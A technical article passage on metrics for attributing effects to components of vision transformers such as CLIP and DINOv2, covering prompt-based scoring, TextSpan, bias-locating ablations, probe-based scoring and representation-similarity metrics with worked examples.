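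In two dimensions, let the cat direction be $t$ = (1, 0) and let $z$ = (2.8, 9.6), so that $|z|$ is 10 and the cosine is 0.28. A component that adds (0, 1) leaves $z \cdot t$ at 2.8 but raises the length to 10.96. The cosine falls to 0.255, which lowers the logit by about 2.5 at a multiplier of 100. The first-order formula gives a fall in cosine of 0.027, and the true fall is 0.025. Ablating this component would raise the cat score, so a researcher might conclude that it suppresses cats, even though it writes nothing along the cat direction.

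Subtracting a second prompt $f$ removes most of this effect:

$$\Delta(\cos_t - \cos_f) \approx \frac{1}{|z|}\left(\delta \cdot (t - f) - (\cos_t - \cos_f)\,\frac{\delta \cdot z}{|z|}\right).$$

The penalty is now proportional to the 0.03 gap between the cosines rather than to 0.28, so it is about a ninth as large. If the component writes nothing towards the collie prompt either, both cosines shrink by the same factor. The logits fall from 28 and 25 to 25.5 and 22.8, and their difference falls from 3 to 2.7.

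The remaining change acts like a higher temperature, so it makes the prediction less certain but can't reorder the prompts. Holding $|z|$ at its clean value, as with LayerNorm's $\sigma$, removes this change from a direct effect. The direct effect on the logit is then $s\,\delta \cdot t / |z|$. For total effects, it makes sense to report the cosine difference with $|z|$ both free and fixed.

In attribution patching, the estimated effects of setting each component to zero must add up to zero, however well the image matches the prompt, because the gradient of a cosine is always perpendicular to $z$ and the components add up to $z$. If a component adds to the length of $z$, a positive estimate therefore means only that, relative to the length it adds, the component points towards the prompt more than $z$ as a whole does.

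### One prompt, a pair, or a whole label set

| Metric | Formula | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | $s\cos(z,t)$ | Nothing | Changes with the length of $z$ and with anything that raises similarity to all prompts |
| Prompt pair | $s\,(\cos(z,t) - \cos(z,f))$ | Whatever affects both prompts equally | The result depends on the foil |
| Softmax over a label set | $\log p_t$ | Whatever affects all the labels equally | The result depends on the list, and saturates |

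With only one prompt, a head that detects photographs in general can look like a cat head, because it raises the similarity to every sentence beginning "a photo of". Subtracting the similarity to the collie prompt cancels most of that increase.

A softmax probability depends on which other labels are on the list. Adding "a photo of a tiger cat", with a similarity of 0.275, to the example above lowers the tabby's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, though the image and encoder are unchanged. ImageNet fixes the list, but with free text the researcher has to publish it so that others can reproduce the numbers.

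Studies can also find components with one metric and test them with another. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP recognizes ideas such as "angry" in icons. They traced positive contributions back from the target word's logit to find the features that lead to it. They then added noise to those features and measured the rise in $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the target word's probability over a vocabulary of abstract words. At one of the stronger noise settings, disturbing the features that carried half of the circuit's flow raised $-\log p_t$ by more than 2, which divides the probability by about 7. A matched random control had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller.

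Features that raise every word's logit equally get credit in the search but not in the test. The search kept only positive contributions, so it could not find features that contribute negatively to the target. Before tracing anything, Ding and colleagues checked that CLIP could do the task, and it ranked the right word first for 74.3% of the images.

### Wording the prompts

The direction $t$ depends on how the prompt is phrased, and so does CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." beat the bare class name by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet. Averaging the text vectors from 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Bare names can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, "crane" can mean the machine or the bird. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog, but the name alone doesn't give the text encoder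 that context. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt helped on that dataset.

Averaging also suits component scoring. It reduces the effects of any one template's wording, and because it combines vectors rather than probabilities, each class still has a single direction. The researcher should scale the average back to length 1, because unit vectors that differ have an average shorter than 1. For example, two prompt vectors with a cosine of 0.8 have an average of length 0.95. Without the rescaling, a class whose 80 prompts agree less with each other would get lower scores for reasons unrelated to the image. For direct effects, repeating the ranking under several templates takes only a few extra dot products, since the components' vectors are already in memory.

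Prompts that share words have similar vectors partly because of those words. Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of the shared part but not all of it, because the text encoder is a transformer and its output is not a sum of separate word vectors. The two prompts in a pair should therefore use the same template. Scoring with "a photo of a tabby cat" minus "a drawing of a Border collie" would credit a head that distinguishes photographs from drawings. Shared words within the labels are harder to handle. ImageNet contains a tiger, a tiger cat and a tiger shark, and part of any similarity between their text vectors may come from the word "tiger".

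*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that pretrained CLIP text encoders favour early tokens and opening summary sentences, so a distinguishing detail at the end of a long prompt may hardly change $t$. CLIP also handles negation unreliably, so "a photo with no dog" is a poor foil for "a photo of a dog". *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) patched activations in CLIP's text encoder on a task where the model was right only 66.9% of the time (490 examples), and it warns that localisation methods may not suit behaviour that is only moderately reliable.

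### Splitting the image vector into heads and patches

Text-based scoring of CLIP's components starts with Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They used the fact that the CLS vector is a sum, and that the projection $P$ into the shared space is linear, to write

$$z = P c_{\text{embed}} + \sum_l P c_{\text{attn}}^{l} + \sum_l P c_{\text{MLP}}^{l}.$$

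Each attention term is a sum over heads and over the positions from which a head draws information, so every combination of position $i$, layer $l$ and head $h$ has its own vector $c_{i,l,h}$ in the same space as the text vectors. In ViT-L/14, with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions, that makes 98,688 vectors per image. Summing them over positions gives one vector per head, and summing them over heads and layers gives one per patch. The dot product of any of these with $t$ measures its direct effect on the prompt's score. Gandelsman and colleagues included LayerNorm's scale in $P$ for each image and split LayerNorm's constant part equally among the terms.

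To find out which terms matter, they replaced some with their averages over ImageNet's validation set and remeasured zero-shot accuracy. Later layers still received their original input, so this ablates only direct effects. The table shows accuracy in percent. The "CLS terms" are what the heads copy from the CLS position itself.

| Model | Unmodified | MLP terms averaged | CLS terms averaged | Both averaged |
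|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Averaging all the attention layers except the last four also changed accuracy little, but averaging those four as well reduced it drastically. So the direct effects that matter for ImageNet accuracy come almost entirely from what the heads in the last four layers copy from image patches.

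The MLPs and early layers may still be important, because a late head can only copy what earlier layers have computed. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), by the same three researchers, studies part of this indirect influence by following MLP neurons through later attention heads to the output. In a 12-layer ViT-B/32, only neurons in fairly late layers had a significant effect of this kind on ImageNet accuracy, and each mattered for fewer than 2% of images. Averaging over a whole dataset would make nearly all of these neurons look negligible.

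### Naming heads with TextSpan

A head's score on one prompt doesn't reveal what else the head does. Gandelsman and colleagues' TextSpan algorithm searches a large pool of sentences for the few that best describe how a head's output varies between images. They used 3,498 general image descriptions from ChatGPT. For one head, the algorithm works like this:

1. Collect the head's output vector for many images, and the text vectors of all the sentences, projected onto the space that the head's outputs span.
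2. For each sentence, take its dot product with every output and compute the variance across images.
3. Keep the sentence with the highest variance.
4. Remove that sentence's direction from all the outputs and from all the remaining sentences.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "warm colours" at (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). The variances of the outputs along these directions are 9, 6.1 and 1, so "red" is chosen first. Removing its direction from the outputs and the pool leaves the outputs at (0, ±1), "warm colours" at (0, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). The variances are now 0.36 and 1, so "striped" is chosen next. Without step 4, the list would fill up with near-synonyms of "red".

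In ViT-L/14, many heads got coherent lists. One head in layer 22 returned "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", and others specialized in colours, counting or places. Gandelsman and colleagues reduced each of the 64 heads in the last four layers to the space spanned by its 60 best sentences and replaced everything else with its average. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. Random directions and common English words did worse than the ChatGPT sentences at every list length they tried. The test shows that each head's 60 directions keep the information needed for ImageNet, but not that each sentence is a correct description.

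A more demanding test used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes water birds and land birds onto matching or mismatching backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of heads whose sentences were about location with their averages. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads also raised it, to 57.7% in the best of five tries, so about 15 of the 25 points are clearly due to choosing heads by their sentences. In ViT-H/14, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

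TextSpan ranks sentences by variance, so a head can have a clear description and still have little influence on the prompts under study. It also returns sentences for every head, whether or not the head has a single role, and Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged that many don't. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) measured this for six CLIP models in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*. They had ChatGPT summarize each late-layer head's sentences in a label, then checked by hand how many heads had at least three sentences that fit the label. The share was 56% in the best model, a ViT-L/14, and 15% in the worst, a ViT-B/32. Heads also often shared labels, especially in the smaller models.

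*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) scores every head by how well its top five sentences fit one concept. Its examples include a layer 21 head labelled "Professions" whose sentences mention Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and a leg. In an experiment, a head's sentences are better evidence than its one-word label. The paper also links CLIP's most informative heads to both better performance and more bias.

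### Images that contain text

Gandelsman and colleagues found a head in layer 22 whose top sentences were all of the form "a photo with the letter V". Heads like this are a problem for any metric based on words. If a photograph of a cat has "goose" written across it, CLIP may classify it as a goose, and patching may then attribute the goose score to a head that recognizes letters, not birds. Captions, watermarks and product labels can cause the same error in ordinary photographs.

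Several results suggest that CLIP processes written words along a partly separate route. Ding and colleagues found that icons consisting mainly of a written word produced a distinct group of paths leading from simple visual features to features for text. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned feature in CLIP that responds to the word "MILK" in a picture.

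Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the heads responsible for CLIP's sensitivity to written text. They argue that text-based decomposition has shown little more than that some heads respond to letters. They instead train a separate sparse dictionary of features for each head and score the features without prompts or class labels. For one score, they paste text onto unlabelled images at known positions and measure how strongly the text patches drive each feature compared with the other patches. Another, the Clarity Score, is the average CLIP similarity between the images that activate a feature most. A feature for written words tends to activate on pictures that otherwise have little in common, so its score is low. But written words also change the CLIP image vectors used to compute this score, so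 it may understate how varied those pictures are.

Liu and colleagues then shifted the attention of the text-related heads from the image patches to the CLS token. Across five CLIP models and four sets of images with misleading text, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, while reducing accuracy on ordinary images by 1% or less. These heads are evidently responsible for much of the effect that written words have on CLIP's predictions.

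The simplest precaution in a patching experiment is to leave out images with legible text, or to score them separately. A researcher who wants to find the text heads can use the text as the corruption. The clean image shows a cat, the corrupted image shows the same cat with "goose" written on it, and the metric is the score for the cat prompt minus the score for the goose prompt.

### Gender and age bias in a CLIP encoder

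In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used text-based scoring to sort 25,416 photographs of people into 42 professions. Their model, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, was 64.3% accurate. It classified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

To find the heads responsible, Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's output over the images of a profession and compared the average with text vectors for the profession and for words such as "woman", "man" and "elderly". They flagged a head if one demographic direction stood out from the others and the head also aligned somewhat with the profession. They then replaced each flagged head's direct contribution with its average.

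They scored bias with Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two categorical variables. Among images of people with the same true profession, it compares the predictions for men with the predictions for women. V is 0 if the model predicts each profession at the same rate for both groups and 1 if no predicted profession occurs in both groups. V doesn't depend on which predictions are right, so a model that called every doctor a nurse would score 0.

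| | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a significant disparity (of 42) | 19 | 7 |
| Heads ablated | 4 | 3 |
| Overall V, before and after | 0.381 → 0.362 | 0.224 → 0.222 |
| Overall V with random heads from the same layers | 0.381 | 0.226 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 64.30% → 64.72% | 64.30% → 64.50% |
| Most discussed case, V before and after | Doctors: 0.399 → 0.212 | Guards: 0.238 → 0.247 |

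Gender bias was fairly concentrated. Among doctors, one head in the last layer, L23H4, accounted for 87% of the reduction in V. Ablating it raised the share of female doctors the model recognized as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%. But ablating all four heads lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because some of their output had helped the model label nurses correctly. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it. Gandelsman and colleagues had earlier labelled the heads of a ViT-L/14 trained on the same dataset, and their top two sentences for L21H2, another of the four, were "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man".

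The same procedure found almost nothing for age. Ablating the three suspected age heads barely changed the overall V and slightly increased it among security guards, the profession with the largest age disparity. Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model encodes age more diffusely, but they acknowledge that their ranking method may work less well for age. The small sample may also be part of the reason, since only 29 of the guards were in the older group. L23H4 was also one of the age heads, and it is the main reason ablating them reduced gender bias by 0.015, most of the reduction achieved by ablating the gender heads.

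The overall V is hard to interpret. It can't be an average of the values for single professions, since only two professions have a gender V above 0.3. It may come from one table that pools all the professions. In that case even a perfect classifier would score above zero, because the professions differ in their share of men and women (the set has 598 male and 158 female craftsmen). The results for single professions don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence.

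The selection procedure also favoured the suspect heads. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds and kept the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and offer the random heads as a check, but they compare an average over ten random draws with the best of many candidate sets. A fairer test would pick the best of equally many random sets, or choose the thresholds on one half of the images and measure V on the other. The drop of 0.187 among doctors is probably too large for selection alone to explain, but this is less clear for the overall drop of 0.019.

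Like a prediction flip, V misses a head that pushes many images slightly towards "nurse" without changing the top label. A prompt pair would detect this. For each head and image, the researcher could take the dot product of the head's output with the nurse vector minus the doctor vector and divide it by the image's $|z|$, then subtract the average over male doctors from the average over female doctors. These differences, together with those of the MLPs and the embedding, add up exactly to the gender gap in the cosine difference. The same calculation for young and old guards would need no thresholds and would show whether the age gap comes from a few heads or from many.

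## Scoring through a trained probe

DINO and its successors provide neither class rows nor text vectors, so researchers usually get the direction $w$ from a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the encoder's features. The probe's logits behave like those of a supervised ViT's head, so the earlier points about foils and saturation still apply. But the encoder never used the probe, and many probes may fit the same labels equally well.

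### The procedure

1. Choose a set of labelled images.
2. Choose the probe's input: the CLS token, the mean of the patch tokens, or both joined into one longer vector.
3. Train the probe on features from the unmodified encoder, without changing the encoder, and check its accuracy on images held out from training.
4. Freeze the probe. Intervene on a component, run the remaining layers, apply the probe to the new final representation, and record the change in its logit difference or accuracy.

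The probe's labels determine which components the experiment can find. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that DINOv2's features are good enough to guide robots and segment images. Scoring with a probe trained on dog breeds would miss most of the components that matter for either task.

The probe's input determines which components can have a direct effect on its output. If the input is the CLS token, only what a component writes to that token has a direct effect. If it is the mean of the patch tokens, only what a component writes at patch positions has a direct effect, and each patch's contribution is divided by the number of patches. If the input joins the two, both have direct effects.

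Some probes pool the patches with learned attention instead of a plain average. *Efficient Probing heads* is a collection of such probes for 37 frozen encoders. Their attention weights depend on the patch tokens, so an intervention can change the weights as well as the tokens being pooled. The score is therefore not linear in the patch tokens, and there is no single $w$.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) applies the basic recipe to sparse autoencoder features. According to the instructions for its code, *Module contrib.classification*, the researcher trains the autoencoder on patch activations from layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16. The probe reads the CLS token from layer 12 and classifies the objects in Caltech-101, a small image dataset. The researcher then edits the layer 11 features and observes how the probe's predictions change. Edits to patch tokens alone can affect the probe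 only through the last layer's attention block. In one of the paper's examples, a feature responds to blue feathers, and suppressing it shifts a classifier's predictions away from blue-feathered bird species.

### Equally accurate probes that give different credit

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognize zebras, and every zebra in the training set stands on savanna grass while no other animal does. Head A writes a "stripes" feature $x_A$ and head B writes a "savanna" feature $x_B$. Both are 1 in every zebra image and 0 in every other image. The probe's score is $w_A x_A + w_B x_B$ plus a constant. Because $x_A = x_B$ throughout the training set, only the sum $w_A + w_B$ affects the probe's predictions there.

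| Weights $(w_A, w_B)$ | Score on a zebra | Fall after ablating A | Fall after ablating B | Fall after ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

All four probes have the same accuracy and loss, but they split the credit 100 to 0, 0 to 100, 50 to 50, and 300 to −200. Only the last column is the same for every probe. Testing on held-out images from the same source doesn't distinguish the probes, because the two features are equal there too. Ablating one head makes the features differ, and the training data never constrained how the probe behaves in that case.

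Regularisation affects which of these solutions the probe learns. An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, keeps $w_A^2 + w_B^2$ small, which gives the equal split. But it also gives larger features a larger share of the score. If head B writes 2 for each zebra instead of 1, the smallest weights that still give a score of 1 are (0.2, 0.4). Head A then contributes 0.2 and head B contributes 0.8, although the two features are equally informative. With an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, head B would contribute the whole score. When the features are the same size, the L1 penalty is equal for the first three rows, so it doesn't determine the split.

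Without any penalty, the split depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent from zero weights also produces the 20 to 80 split when B's feature is twice as large. Adam gives both weights the value 1/3, so the split is 33 to 67. If the weights start at random values, their initial difference along any direction that the data don't constrain remains after training.

This can happen even when no features match perfectly. A ViT-Base representation has 768 dimensions, so a probe trained on 700 images has at least 68 directions along which its weights can change without affecting any training score. Even with more images, strongly correlated features leave some directions only weakly constrained.

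A mean-difference probe needs no training. Its direction is the average feature vector of the zebra images minus the average of the others. It has no random start, so anyone with the same images gets the same direction. In the example, it splits the credit 50 to 50 when the features are equal and 20 to 80 when B's feature is twice as large. However, it credits every feature that differs on average, even if the classifier doesn't need it. Suppose grass appears in 80% of the zebra images and 20% of the others, and stripes still identify zebras perfectly. The mean difference is (1, 0.6), so the savanna head gets 0.36 of a total of 1.36, or 26%, while a least-squares probe would give it nothing.

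Adding images in which the features disagree, such as zebras in a stable and antelopes on the savanna, makes the weights (1, 0) fit better than the alternatives. The researcher has to know which features go together to choose these images, and this doesn't help when two heads both detect stripes, since no ordinary photograph will separate the heads. In that case it makes sense to ablate them together and report their joint effect. Training the probe several times, from different starting weights and on different samples of images, shows how much the individual scores depend on the probe.

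### Frozen, retrained and intermediate probes

A frozen probe measures how much an intervention changes the score along one fixed direction, which makes it the closest substitute for a model's own classification head. However, its scores can change even when no information is lost. If an attention head writes nearly the same vector for every image, replacing its output with zero shifts every representation by about the same amount. This changes the frozen probe's scores and may lower its accuracy, although the images are as easy to tell apart as before. Replacing the output with its average over images avoids this problem.

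Retraining the probe after the intervention tests whether any linear classifier can still recover the labels. In the zebra example, a probe retrained without head A would learn to use savanna grass and reach full accuracy. The same would happen without head B, so retraining would give both heads a score of zero. Those scores are correct as a test of whether the information survives, but they are a poor guide to which heads supplied it. Scoring the 144 heads of a ViT-Base this way also takes 144 passes over the training images and 144 new probes, whereas a frozen probe needs only the test images. Differences between training runs can also hide small effects.

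A probe at an intermediate layer shows what the encoder has computed by that point. Later layers can't affect the probe's output, so it suits questions about where a piece of information first appears. But the model may never use the information the probe detects, and it may use other information that the probe can't detect.

### The counting study

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching in a vision transformer that counts objects. They took a 12-layer ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on synthetic images of black shapes. Each shape was a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three, and every other patch was empty. They made 100 images for each count from 1 to 10 and used three quarters for training. The fine-tuned model reached 100% accuracy on the rest.

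In the main patching experiment, the clean image contains a square (object A) and a rectangle (object B), and the model answers 2. The corrupted image lacks B, and the model answers 1. The metric is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1". Huang and Chang repeated six interventions at every layer:

| What they copied | Direction | Where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Object B's patches | Clean to corrupted | Early layers, from 1 to 2 |
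| Empty patches at B's location | Corrupted to clean | Early layers, from 2 to 1 |
| Object A's patch | Clean to corrupted | Middle layers, from 1 to 2 |
| Object A's patch | Corrupted to clean | Middle layers, from 2 to 1 |
| CLS token | Clean to corrupted | Final layers, from 1 to 2 |
| CLS token | Corrupted to clean | Final layers, from 2 to 1 |

The surprising results are for object A. A is in both images, so its patch starts out identical in the two runs, and copying it at the start has no effect. By the middle layers, attention has added information to A's activation from the rest of the image, including some about whether B is present. Copying that activation changes the count even though no object appears or disappears.

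Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens. For each image they sampled one object patch, one background patch and the CLS token, and they measured accuracy on held-out images. Set beside the patching results, the probes disagree with them in three places:

| Token and depth | Probe accuracy | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch, middle layers | Rising, but imprecise | Changes the answer |
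| Object patch, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, final layers | High | Changes the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object patches to the CLS token. A patched CLS token therefore gets overwritten, while a patched object token still affects later layers. By the final layers the CLS token has settled, and the count stored in the patches is no longer passed to it. They call this account preliminary.

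Part of the disagreement comes from the architecture, because a standard ViT head doesn't use the last layer's output patch tokens. The loss of influence in the layers just before the last one is a real finding about this model.

The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The probe had to choose the exact count from ten options, whereas patching only had to change the model's answer between 1 and 2. If a patch token encoded only that there is another object somewhere, patching it could change the answer even though a probe could not read the exact count from it. The probes also had about 750 training images for 768 dimensions, so some of their errors may come from overfitting. A probe trained only to separate images with one object from images with two would be a fairer comparison.

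The larger examples fit the idea of partial information. In one, the clean image had a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's clean activation moved the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0) but left it at 1 at layers 9 to 11. Copying the rectangle and one square moved it to 3 at layers 6 and 7 and to 2 at layer 8. Copying the rectangle with any two squares never restored the correct count of 4. In a three-object example, copying both squares into an image that contained only those two restored the full count of 3 at layers 6 to 9. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs and report that the patterns were general.

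Accuracy and logit differences can miss partial progress on ordered labels such as counts. If the clean answer is 4 and a patch moves the model's answer from 1 to 3, accuracy does not change, and the difference between the logits for "4" and "1" may barely change. The expected count, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, would reflect the shift.

The CLS result matters most for probe metrics. Ranking components by their effect on a probe of the middle-layer CLS token would identify the components that write the count there. But in this model, swapping that token for one with a different count doesn't change the answer. Scoring at the final representation only partly avoids this problem, because whatever uses the encoder's output may not depend on the information the probe reads.

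### DINOv2's ImageNet head

DINOv2's official ImageNet classifier, a linear probe that its developers trained after the self-supervised stage, reads the CLS token joined to the average of the patch tokens:

$$\ell_k = u_k \cdot z_{\text{CLS}} + v_k \cdot \bar z_{\text{patch}} + b_k.$$

For ViT-Base, the probe has 1,536 inputs per class. A component that writes at a patch position has a direct effect through $v_k$, but a 224 × 224 pixel image has 256 patches, so the effect of writing at just one of them is divided by 256.

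By default, the official code loads another version, which reads the CLS token from each of the last four layers, together with the patch average. In a 12-layer encoder, a layer 9 head's output at the CLS position is present in all four CLS vectors, while a layer 12 head contributes to only one. The direct effect of the layer 9 head is the sum of four dot products, each with its own weights and LayerNorm scale. Anyone who reports component scores from "the DINOv2 head" should state which version they used.

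Researchers also apply classification heads to individual patches. Joseph passed every patch token of a ViT through its class head, as if each were the CLS token, and obtained rough segmentation maps. This doesn't work directly when the head's input is the CLS token joined with the patch average. For such a head, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, replaced the CLS token with the patch token and kept the patch average. To check whether this substitution distorted the results, they also trained new heads on the CLS token alone.

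The table gives the percentage of images in which the true class's average score was higher on the object's patches than on the background patches. The images come from PartImageNet++, a set of ImageNet images with the objects outlined. Accuracy is on ImageNet's validation set, and "reg" marks models with registers.

| Model | Accuracy, official head | Accuracy, CLS-only head | Object above background, official | Object above background, CLS-only |
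|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.1 | 80.3 | 96.7 | 97.2 |
| ViT-S, reg | 80.8 | 80.2 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| ViT-B | 84.3 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| ViT-B, reg | 84.4 | 83.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| ViT-L | 86.1 | 85.6 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| ViT-L, reg | 86.5 | 85.9 | 41.1 | 39.2 |
| ViT-g | 86.6 | 86.1 | 75.6 | 70.5 |
| ViT-g, reg | 87.0 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 96.5 |

The patch average adds only 0.4 to 0.8 points of accuracy, and the patch scores change by at most 5.1 points. The choice of encoder matters far more. With ViT-L and registers, the object's patches outscore the background in only 41.1% of images, even though its classifier is among the most accurate in the table. In the last layer of ViT-L without registers, the object's patches tended to score higher for non-animals but showed no clear pattern for animals.

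The comparison is narrower than it looks, because both columns test weights that learned to read the CLS token. When a patch token $z_i$ takes the place of the CLS token, the official head gives

$$u_k \cdot z_i + v_k \cdot \bar z_{\text{patch}} + b_k.$$

The last two terms are the same for every patch in an image, so they cancel when the background score is subtracted from the object score. The result depends only on $u_k$, not on $v_k$, the weights learned for patches. A patch's direct contribution to the class score is $v_k \cdot z_i / 256$, which may have the opposite sign. With hypothetical values of $u_k \cdot z_i = 5$ and $v_k \cdot z_i = -1$, the map would show strong support for the class from a patch that slightly lowers its score. A map of $v_k \cdot z_i$ would show what most people mean by a patch's contribution.

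Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model's class scores can leave the patch scores undetermined. They analysed a small transformer with a single attention head, on a task where one position holds an object and the rest hold noise. A number $\alpha$ scales what the CLS token reads from the patches. For every positive $\alpha$, and every $\alpha$ of −1 or below, some setting of the other weights makes the model an optimal classifier with the same logits. The object's patch scores higher than the background on average when $\alpha$ is positive, and lower when it is −1 or below. The difference shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows large in either direction. The patches can therefore store their evidence with either sign, as long as attention reverses negative evidence on the way to the CLS token. The training loss is the same for all these solutions, as it is for the rows of the zebra table.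 The proof covers a toy model, so it doesn't explain why ViT-L behaves differently from ViT-B.

### Cross-entropy for DINO's sparse autoencoders

The Prisma toolkit includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of a DINO ViT-Base, and its table of results shows how a probe metric works on a model without class scores. The test replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_t$ over images, where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct class. Replacing the activations with zeros gives the lower reference point. At layer 0 the loss was 1.885 in the clean run, 1.937 with the reconstruction, and 7.271 with zeros, so

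$$\frac{7.271 - 1.937}{7.271 - 1.885} = 0.990.$$

Prisma's table gives 99.04%, and the small difference comes from rounding.

A loss of 7.271 fits a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for which guessing uniformly would give a loss of $\ln 1000 = 6.91$. It isn't clear which classifier was used, since several exist for the same encoder. *in1k head for vit base patch16 224*, for example, is an independently trained linear head with an accuracy of 77.59%, but nothing links it to Prisma's results. The clean loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.15 for the correct class. That is low for a head that accurate, but it doesn't rule this one out, because a classifier can often choose the right class while giving it a low probability. Without the classifier's weights, nobody can reproduce the numbers or tell which directions in DINO's output lower the loss.

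The percentage also makes reconstructions look better than they are. Erasing the image gives a loss of at least 6.91 on a balanced set of 1,000 classes, so the denominator is about 5 or more for any autoencoder. If a reconstruction raised the loss by 0.5, the probability of the correct class would fall by about 39%, but the score would still be 90.7%. At layer 0, the loss actually rose by 0.052, which corresponds to a fall of about 5%. Prisma's users can judge reconstruction quality better from the losses than from the percentage.

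At some layers the recovered percentage exceeds 100, which means the classifier's loss was lower on the reconstruction than on the original activations. The reconstruction may have removed variation that misled the classifier. It may also have made an overconfident classifier less confident. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, is right on 80% of images, and always has a logit gap of 4. Its loss is 0.82. If a reconstruction halves every gap, the loss falls to 0.53, though no prediction changes.

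The earlier project *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* reported a similar result, in which inserting a sparse autoencoder lowered CLIP's own contrastive loss on images paired with template captions. But the autoencoder's dog features mixed many breeds, so the lower loss did not mean that the features kept every distinction between classes.

To test whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, a researcher could instead use the KL divergence from the clean predictions, computed with the same classifier. It is zero only when the predictions match, so an accidental improvement counts as a change and the recovered fraction can't exceed 1. Comparing encoders needs more care because each has its own probe and clean loss. Gohil, Sheng and Feng note in *ViSAEBench* that vision sparse autoencoders have no standard evaluation protocol. In their tests of 60 autoencoders on five ViT-Base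 encoders, most of the variation came from the encoder, and the metrics did not always agree.

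## Scoring an encoder by its representation alone

A probe needs labels, and the effect it attributes to each component depends on its training data. Comparing representations directly avoids both problems. In the formulas below, $z$ is the final representation after an intervention, $z_{\text{clean}}$ and $z_{\text{corr}}$ are the final representations from the clean and corrupted runs, and a hat marks a vector scaled to length 1.

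| Metric | Formula | Extra data | Linear in $z$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to clean | $\lVert z - z_{\text{clean}} \rVert$ | None | No |
| Cosine to clean | $\hat z \cdot \hat z_{\text{clean}}$ | None | No |
| Dot product with clean | $z \cdot z_{\text{clean}}$ | None | Yes |
| Projection on the corrupted-to-clean line | $\dfrac{(z - z_{\text{corr}}) \cdot (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}})}{\lVert z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}} \rVert^2}$ | The corrupted run | Yes |
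| Reference set minus foil set | $\hat z \cdot (\text{mean}_{r}\, \hat z_r - \text{mean}_{f}\, \hat z_f)$ | Images for both sets | Yes, once the length of $z$ is fixed |
| Neighbour agreement | $\lvert N_k(z) \cap N_k(z_{\text{clean}}) \rvert / k$ | A bank of images | No |

$N_k(z)$ is the set of $k$ images in the bank whose representations are closest to $z$. The fourth column matters because only a linear metric splits into direct effects that add up to the total.

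### One patch under three metrics

For example, a two-dimensional representation might be (0, 0) in the corrupted run and (3, 4) in the clean run. Head A writes the 3 and head B writes the 4. Patching head A alone gives (3, 0).

- Projection: (3, 0) · (3, 4) = 9, and the squared length of the corrupted-to-clean line is 25, so the patch recovers 9/25 = 0.36.
- Euclidean distance: the corrupted run is 5 away from clean and the patched run is 4 away, so the patch recovers 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.
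- Cosine: 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6.

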